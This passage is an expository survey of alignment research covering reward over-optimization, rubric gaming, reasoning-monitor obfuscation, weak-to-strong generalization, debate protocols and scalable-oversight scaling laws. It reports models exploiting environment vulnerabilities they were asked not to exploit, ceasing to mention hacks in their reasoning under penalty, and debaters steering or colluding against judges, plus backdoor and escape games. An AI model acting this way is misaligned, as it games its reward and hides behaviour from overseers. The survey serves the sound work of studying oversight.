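### Judging the answer or judging each step

Suppose a patient takes 5 mg of warfarin each weekday and 2.5 mg each weekend day, and asks a model for the weekly total. The model writes that five times 5 is 20, that two times 2.5 is 10, and that the total is 30 mg. Both multiplications are wrong, but the total is right because the errors cancel.

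Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer despite two wrong multiplications gets full marks, and training makes the bad arithmetic more likely. Process supervision scores each step, so it would mark both multiplications as wrong. It also shows which step made a fifty-step solution fail.

However, labelling the steps takes longer and often requires an expert. Developers therefore train process reward models to predict the labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) does this for reasoning in biology, using a method that selects the most valuable labels from an imperfect set. A process reward model is still a learned approximation of correctness, so a policy can learn to write steps that score highly without being correct.

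### Why too much optimization makes answers worse

Any of these rewards can differ from what people want, and a policy trained on one for long enough tends to exploit the differences. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward through these differences instead of doing the task, and over-optimization when further training raises the reward but lowers true quality.

A third answer added to the example shows how this happens. Answer C recommends ibuprofen and quotes an invented clinical guideline in support. The starting policy gives it once in a thousand replies, so none of the raters ever saw it. Its true value is −3, but the reward model has learned that answers quoting guidelines are usually good, and scores it 4. The formula for the best policy then gives these results as the developers relax the drift penalty:

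| Drift penalty λ | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 59.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 52% | 47% | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 62% | 34% | 3% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 9% | 46% | 2.28 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 3.99 | −2.99 |

At first, training mostly replaces answer B with answer A, and the patient benefits. Later, answer C becomes the most common. Developers who watched only the reward model's score would see steady improvement throughout.

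*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models of various sizes on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

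They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one the reward model likes most. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (β here has nothing to do with the rater's consistency). The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. The drift penalty did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance. It worked like stopping the training early, though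 the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

Random errors alone need not cause the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score always raises the expected true value. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by half a point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by its score does no harm. The damage comes from errors like the one on answer C, where the reward model greatly overrates an answer the policy can produce.

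Skipping the reward model does not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to

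√(min{*K*, ln *M*})

where *K* is the amount of drift the developers allow and *M* is the number of comparisons. Allowing more drift than about ln *M* therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on *M* by having a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), those 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

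The formula fitted well. For the smallest reward model, however, plain ln *M* fitted about as well, and the data ruled out only much faster growth. The experiment also left out human raters' systematic errors, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition.

### Over-optimization with rubrics and tests

Rubrics have the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had two AI graders score its answers to a separate set of medical questions. The weaker grader also supplied the training reward, while the stronger one played no part in training. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the weaker grader's score climbed to 72%. If the stronger grader were only harsher, its scores would have been lower throughout, but that would not explain why they fell as the other's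 rose.

To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models check the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met at each checkpoint. With a weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. In these cases, the grader had often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. For example, such a grader would accept an answer that warns only about aspirin when the criterion asks for a warning about both ibuprofen and aspirin.

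With a much better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Even so, judges who assessed the answers without the rubric preferred the original model, while those who had the rubric preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The training rubrics mostly rewarded including information, so the model learned to include more of it.

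*Better Call Reward* (2026) found that training a legal model made its answers 86 words longer on average and added citations and legal jargon, but lowered its accuracy on 320 held-out questions by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to hide a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. For their largest model, this raised the score the stronger grader gave late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Another option is to collect new judgements as the policy changes, so that raters eventually see answer C and can reject it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of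 Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model this way slows over-optimization, but with diminishing returns.

Automatic checks hold up better when they test the actual result. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the best of many attempts at a task. Choosing by running the code kept raising the true score as the number of attempts grew, up to 0.83. With a learned verifier, the score peaked at around 512 attempts and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. The paper's conclusion that reality is the one reward a policy cannot game is too optimistic for most training, where the program checks only a handful of tests and the policy may be able to tamper with them. Researchers at UK AISI told open models about vulnerabilities in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning.

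### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reveals a hack. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a weaker model that read this reasoning could be far better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. Penalizing a model for what such a monitor finds may not stop the hacking, because the model can also avoid the penalty by writing about its hacks less, which may be easier to learn than hacking less.

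Google reported an accidental example of this in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the analysis from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

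During training, language about hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while the features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacking itself rose by about 26%, unmentioned hacks became roughly four times as frequent.

The penalty is a likely cause, because the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where Google removed the reasoning from view. This is only one pair of small runs, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large run.

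The practical lesson is to avoid applying the reward to the reasoning, but this is easy to get wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same kind of mistake at another leading company ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). The drift penalty might also contribute to the mismatch between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. In the AISI experiments, the reasoning of a model trained with the penalty did not match its hacking, while the reasoning of a model trained without the penalty did match. Possibly, the penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the starting model would have written, and the starting model did not write about hacking. This comparison also involved only two runs.

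### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In the cases discussed so far, errors in the judgements have made the policy worse. Researchers hope that a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's labels and become more accurate than those labels, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. They usually test this by using a small model to supervise a large one, the student, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. They compare the student with the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 75% of the time, the student 85% and the correctly trained model 95%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

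The argument that this can work has four premises:

1. The strong model already represents the relevant distinction, such as which medical claims are true, because it learned it in pre-training.
2. The weak labels agree with the truth more often than not.
3. The weak supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern that the strong model can easily learn.
4. Training stops before the strong model memorizes individual mistakes.

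If all four hold, the rule that best explains the labels is the true one, and the strong model adopts it. Training then draws out knowledge the model already had, even if the supervisor lacks it.

Pre-training is the usual explanation for the student's advantage. *DC-W2S*, for instance, attributes the student's success to its better internal representations. But pre-training may not be strictly necessary. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Medvedev and colleagues that a strong student can outperform its supervisor even in random-feature networks, which are very simple models with mostly fixed, random parts.

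The premise about mistakes is much more doubtful. Suppose a rater judges medical claims and gets a quarter of them wrong. If the errors are random, the student cannot predict them, so the best it can do is learn which claims are true. But if the errors are all the claims about painkillers, the student can fit the labels perfectly by learning to judge every claim correctly except those about painkillers, and its accuracy will be 75%, the same as the rater's. A large language model was trained on an enormous amount of text by people with false beliefs, so it may learn to predict what people believe as easily as what is true.

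*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a theorem by Charikar and colleagues that relates the student's gain to its misfit, the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the weak labels. Under favourable assumptions, the student's average squared error is at most the labels' error minus the misfit. If the labels' error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that copies the labels perfectly has no misfit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will improve on them.

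Experiments have repeatedly produced students that outperform their supervisors, but *Trust Functions* reports a persistent gap between these students and models trained on correct labels. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do far more harm when the student faces kinds of question it wasn't trained on. It proposes using a model's internal activations to predict which weak labels are correct, then training on those. This is promising if the activations contain the right answer even when the output is wrong, but learning to read them requires some reliable labels to start with.

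*Accuracy Is Not Value* proposes choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits from it, not by accuracy alone. In the painkiller example, a rater who is right 70% of the time but errs at random could be a better teacher than the one who is right 75% of the time but has a consistent blind spot. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also cites active research on distribution shifts and misleading correlations.

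A harder objection is that researchers need the correct labels to know that a student has beaten its supervisor. On a question that no person can answer, a student that disagrees with its human supervisors might have avoided their errors or made one of its own, and researchers cannot tell which from the supervisors' labels. A small model's mistakes may also be quite unlike those of a human expert.

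## Procedures for judging work a person cannot check alone

Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor's mistakes in the labels and relies on the student not to learn them. The alternative is to help the supervisor make fewer mistakes. A rater who would miss the false sentence in the warfarin answer might notice it with help from an AI system, but that system may be no more trustworthy than the one that wrote the answer.

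### Four ways to help a judge

In critique, a model reads the answer and points out possible flaws, which a person then checks. A critic of the warfarin answer might object to sentence 27, so the person only has to look up that claim. However, the critic can miss the error or make a convincing objection to a true sentence. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) place critique in a hierarchy of task difficulty. People can do the easiest tasks themselves and can judge the results of somewhat harder ones. For harder tasks still, they can judge the result only after a critic has pointed out its flaws. For even harder tasks, they also need a critic to help them judge the criticisms.

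Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, splits a hard question into smaller ones. To decide whether the warfarin answer is safe, a person might ask which drugs it mentions and whether each one interacts with warfarin, and give these questions to copies of a model. The person combines the replies into an overall answer, which should be better than the person or the model could give alone. Developers then train a new model to produce that overall answer directly. In the next round, the new model answers the smaller questions, so the person can take on a harder one. Researchers also study the splitting on its own and call it factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person dividing a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

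Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses AI to help people evaluate answers. Developers first train assistants for narrow jobs that people can judge, such as finding the official guidance on a drug. People use the assistants' findings to rate complete answers about warfarin, and a reward model learns from those ratings. The policy trained on that reward can later help people evaluate something harder, such as a treatment plan. Unlike amplification, which trains a model to imitate what a person with help would answer, recursive reward modelling trains it to produce answers that person would approve. The model can therefore find answers the person would never have written, including bad ones that look good.

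Debate sets two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, against each other. In Irving and colleagues' version, both see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner whichever one said the most useful true thing. Suppose Alice offers the warfarin answer and Bob offers the same answer with sentence 27 corrected. Bob points to the difference, Alice replies that a low dose of ibuprofen is harmless, and Bob quotes a drug leaflet that warns against it. Debaters can show the judge small parts of a large document in this way, as long as they cannot fake those parts.

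A debate follows a single line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. The debaters don't have to list every detail of each destination, such as its beaches and temperatures, because a debater with a better argument would have used it.

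Both debaters can give the same answer, so the rules do not require either to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the debate.

### The argument behind them

The case for these procedures has four premises:

1. Checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
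2. A hard question splits into parts that people can judge.
3. A true claim is easier to defend than a false one.
4. These advantages last as AI systems become more capable than their judges.

The board game Go shows why checking work might be easier than producing it. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, is good. But if two copies of the program finish the game, the novice can count the score, which is evidence about which copy chose the better moves.

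Most questions cannot be settled by counting a score, so the judge has to decide whether an argument is sound. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If the judge thinks ibuprofen is safe, a debater who argues otherwise may rely on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest training people to judge, giving more weight to better judges, and taking majority votes, though voting would not correct a misconception the judges share.

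The judge may also not know the technical terms used in a debate. Debaters disputing a proof thousands of pages long could narrow their disagreement to one logical step, but that step might involve functors and adjoints. Irving and colleagues think someone who knows basic mathematics could check the step's logic without knowing what those words mean, though they expect readers to feel uneasy about this.

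Splitting a question into parts has problems too. A judge could correctly approve each of the warfarin answer's forty sentences, but if none of them mentioned painkillers, the patient might still take ibuprofen. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that some parts will still need contested judgement. It gives the example of assessing whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers, where someone has to decide how relevant each experiment is and experts may disagree. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often this is true in alignment research.

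The same paper warns that combining judgments about the parts of a question can produce overconfidence if their errors are correlated. Suppose three studies find a drug combination safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1%. If the only possible flaw is in a database they all share, the chance is 10%. A judge who assessed each study correctly but assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. According to the paper, existing procedures have no satisfactory way of handling such correlations.

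### What debate could settle in principle

Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The problems that the judge can then decide depend on how much the debaters may say about the question *q*:

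| Help for the judge | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One statement from Alice | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| A statement from Alice and a reply from Bob | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y* | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of alternating statements | Alice has a winning statement at each turn, whatever Bob replies | PSPACE |

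NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE is short because, by a standard theorem, each can be written in the form shown in the last row.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a debate works. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split the claim in half, and says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half, which really has two. Alice splits that half into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second part. Alice then claims that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15 is prime. Bob challenges the claim about 14 and 15, so Alice has to name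 the prime, and she says 15. The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge has done some addition and checked whether one number is prime. A debate over the number of primes below 2^100 would need only 100 halvings, though the range contains about 10^30 numbers. If Alice gives the correct total, she can also split it correctly at every step, so Bob has nothing to challenge.

The result from Irving and colleagues shows that, in theory, a weak judge need not limit what strong debaters can truthfully establish, though they do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) question whether an AI system's advantage is best described as computing power. They expect the advantage to come more from having learned facts about the world that people have not. They also point out that training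 may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists.

### When a lie is easier to build than to find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of Alice's claim is wrong. But a debater with limited computing power may know that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Beth Barnes with identifying this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

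A false claim is easier to defend than to refute when neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument for it. Suppose Alice defends the ibuprofen sentence with a hundred-step argument about how the body processes the two drugs. One step is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob may be sure the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from hospital statistics, but a step he picks at random has a 99% chance of being sound. The judge cannot reject every long argument, because a true claim may also need a hundred steps.

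*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols for a limited class of problems which guarantee that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The guarantee uses two probabilities, *c* above one half and *s* below it. If the claim is true, an honest debater, Alice, wins with probability at least *c*, whatever her opponent Bob does. If it is false, an honest Bob limits Alice's chance of winning to at most *s*.

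The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is. If a model drafts a contract, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. This is possible because one debater, Alice, sets out the reasoning step by step, and the other, Bob, looks for a bad step to show the judge. During training, the debaters predict what people would say about the remaining steps, so people don't have to judge them. In use, the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects, and no person takes part.

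Debate is limited to questions where the honest debater can write out reasoning that people could have checked with enough time. A model might recognize from patterns in millions of patient records that a drug combination is dangerous, but be unable to give such reasoning. The debaters may also have too much work to do. If a claim splits into 99 parts and each part splits the same way, three levels of splitting produce 970,299 parts.

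In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to cover more problems. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, and Alice chooses an estimate to dispute in the next round. Bob no longer has to find the false step in the hundred-step argument and can instead say that each step is 99% likely to be true, which makes the conclusion only 37% likely if the steps are independent.

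However, Bob could do the same to an honest Alice whose hundred steps are all true. An estimate of 99% for a true step is only slightly wrong, so Alice has no single estimate worth disputing. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates for individual steps do not change the conclusion.

Li and colleagues (October 2026) handle the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a part at random for the next round. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false.

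One example is a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice lists 66 papers that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding an error is at least 17/66, or about 1 in 4. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single error is enough to overturn the claim, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 50.

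The protocol measures this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each part gets a nonnegative weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. Bob picks parts with probability proportional to their weights, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

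After *d* levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching it, which is far less work than checking 970,299 parts. Honesty is the best strategy here on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average and requires Bob's strategy to depend on Alice's.

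Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. A checker who asks *m* questions can distinguish a true claim from some false one with an advantage of at most *m*/ρ^*d*, so the number of questions must grow with ρ^*d*.

The claim that the warfarin answer contains no errors has the highest possible sensitivity, ρ = 40, because one false sentence overturns it. If Bob knows that sentence 27 is false, ordinary critique is enough. Otherwise, his chance of picking it is 1 in 40, and under a limit of ρ = 4 Alice could not make the claim at all. She could argue that at least 31 of the 40 sentences are true, since ten would have to be false to overturn that, but this is of little use to the patient.

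### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate combined, to always reach the right verdict. The debate itself can be much longer.

Their central proof concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice says that a circuit with *s* gates outputs 0 and Bob says that it outputs 1. The debate has three steps:

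1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, either because its value does not follow from its inputs or because it is the output gate and Alice has written 1.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the objection is correct, and otherwise Alice wins.

Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂(*s*) bits, and the three values take one bit each. The judge therefore reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

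To complete the proof, we need to show that the debater who is right can always win. If the true output is 0, Alice writes down the true values. Every value then follows from its inputs and the output gate shows 0, so any objection fails.

Suppose the true output is 1. If Alice has written 1 at the output gate, Bob names that gate. If she has written 0 there, at least one of her values is wrong. The first wrong value, in the order the circuit computes them, has correct inputs because they come earlier. It therefore cannot follow from those inputs, and Bob wins by naming its gate.

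A circuit with 2^20 gates, or 1,048,576, requires 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds only one more.

This is close to the minimum. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^*k* different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, each of those bits must be among these positions, so *k* must be at least log₂(*n*). Letting the judge choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

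The same method shortens the judge's own work. If deciding a debate takes a long calculation, Alice can write it out and Bob can point to any mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads on the order of log *n* bits can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly, and no others. This class is PSPACE plus a limited amount of fixed advice for each length of question. They also show why it would be hard to prove that a problem requires much more reading. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂(*n*) + 6 bits would mean that circuits for that problem need at least 8*n* gates, well above the best bound the paper cites, about 5*n*.

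The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, that everyone knows the circuit, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The last assumption matters most for the warfarin answer. A circuit could take forty bits, each recording whether one sentence is true, and output 1 only if all of them are 1. It needs 39 gates, so the judge would read at most nine bits. But one of those could be the bit for sentence 27, and the rater does not know whether that sentence is true. The paper describes its results as strong theoretical support for debate in practice. That is too generous, because the paper leaves open what happens when debaters have limited computing power or the bits are human judgements.

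### When the judge makes mistakes

Researchers at UK AISI studied how a debate could withstand systematic human error. They assume people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Bob can therefore also choose a set of questions, no more than ε of the total, and replace the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that survives errors in any such set.

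How often a human judge is wrong depends on which questions the judge is asked. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they usually meet, but debaters influence the final question the judge answers. They might learn to end nearly every debate on a question from that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debates end on, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

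A commenter on the proposal suggested that Bob may also have too much power. Questions about warfarin and ibuprofen are a tiny fraction of all the questions people could face. If Bob can choose the set after seeing the topic, he could rewrite every relevant answer, and Alice would lose even when telling the truth. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Someone replied with the suggestion of raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little, which bases ε on usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

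People's answers can also vary at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a protocol for this from the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate. At each step, Alice estimates the probability that the answer is yes, and a random number neither debater controls decides the outcome. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge samples the answer to that one question many times and compares the average with Alice's estimate.

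The number of samples does not grow with the length of the task, but it is very large. It equals 192*d*² log 100, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up and *K* measures how strongly errors in individual steps affect the final result. With *K* = 1, the judge would need more than 19 million human answers to a single question. Practice may require far fewer, because proofs often use much larger constants than necessary.

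Holland and colleagues themselves raised the concern, in September 2026, that debaters can reach the right verdict and still steer what the judge learns along the way. With *K* = 1, the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600 in Alice's estimates. Alice can shift every estimate within that range to convey a message unrelated to the question, and the amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a debater could prove that ibuprofen is dangerous using accurate evidence chosen to promote a rival painkiller. The researchers propose checking for a consistent bias across several rounds, which leaves less room for such steering but gives the judge more work.

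Another paper from September 2026 studies people who know the right check and carry it out wrongly. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person questions a single model and accepts its claim after enough successful checks. Suppose a false claim passes a properly executed check with probability *q*, and the person executes each check properly with probability *c*. In the worst case, the claim passes every bungled check, so its chance of passing *n* checks is

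(1 − *c*(1 − *q*))^*n*

A true claim can also fail if the model responds badly or the person makes a mistake. If the model responds adequately with probability *a* and the person judges correctly with probability *c*, a true claim's chance of passing all *n* checks is guaranteed to be at least (*ac*)^*n*. Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

Splitting a review into smaller checks can still help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a matrix product, a calculation on grids of numbers, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. A person who redoes the whole multiplication can make enough errors to accept up to 6.2% of false claims. If the person instead spends the same effort on five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, they accept up to 3.3% of false claims and at least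 91% of true ones. However, these figures are based on assumed levels of mental effort, and the study had no human participants. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets both targets.

Random checks are much worse at finding a single false sentence. Suppose a person checks randomly chosen sentences from the 40 in the warfarin answer and does 90% of the checks correctly. Each check could miss the false sentence with probability 1 − 0.9 × 1/40, or 97.75%, so the person would need 132 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. Checking every sentence twice would take 80 checks and miss the error at most 1% of the time, if the two checks of each sentence were independent. But a person who believes ibuprofen is safe would probably miss the error both times.

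Wrong verdicts can do further damage when developers use debate for training. Lechner and colleagues model a learner that proposes an answer in each round and sees only the judge's verdict on the debate, never the correct answer. They construct cases in which the learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* corrupted verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 10, 100 corrupted verdicts would cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answers, and corrupting 100 of them would cause not much more than 100 mistakes. Real tasks may be less fragile, but the constructed cases rule out a general guarantee that rare judging errors cause only rare mistakes.

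Competition between the debaters can also be harmful. In some of Lechner and colleagues' cases, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried that, during training, two debaters might become honest and forget how to expose lies because there were none to expose, so that the first to start lying again would win.

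### When the gap in ability grows

A novice can count the score in a game of Go no matter how strong the players are. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests how well oversight holds up in four games between AI models. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In Debate, the Guard is a judge who reads three rounds of argument between two models defending opposite answers. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it.

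The researchers played many models against each other and gave each one an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. The ratings predict that

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

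Debate gave the most encouraging result. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth, greater ability made little difference to either side. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gained more from greater ability than the Guard did, mainly because more capable models produced working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to detect.

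Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and the best number of steps, the estimated chances of success were:

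| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right in half of all debates, so even the figure for Debate is hardly better than chance. This is compatible with the encouraging result for single debates, because a weak judge may do little better than guessing, however capable the debaters are. In general, the chances fall further as the gap grows.

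These are extrapolations from games in which the models were prompted to misbehave and all the judges were AI models. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If each overseer shared the blind spots of the model before it, the same deception could succeed at every step. The debate experiment assumed that the two debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

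## What experiments show about assisted judges

Suppose a critic's objections help raters notice the ibuprofen sentence in the warfarin answer, making their verdicts more accurate. If developers then train on those verdicts, the assistant may learn to write false sentences that the critic misses, and the critic may learn to make false objections that raters believe. A procedure that makes judges more accurate on a fixed set of answers can therefore still fail as a training reward. Most experiments have tested only the judges' accuracy, but a few, mostly from 2026, have also trained models on the verdicts.

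### Checking non-experts against experts

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests oversight methods on questions for which experts can supply the right answers. The judges are non-experts who know less than the AI system. For example, members of the public would question an assistant about the drug warfarin and reach a verdict, which a pharmacist would then check. If their verdicts match the pharmacist's, pharmacists might be able to use the same method to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

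In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people chatted with a language model before answering difficult questions. They did better than the model alone and better than people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation Bias* and suggested that participants may often have answered the exam questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

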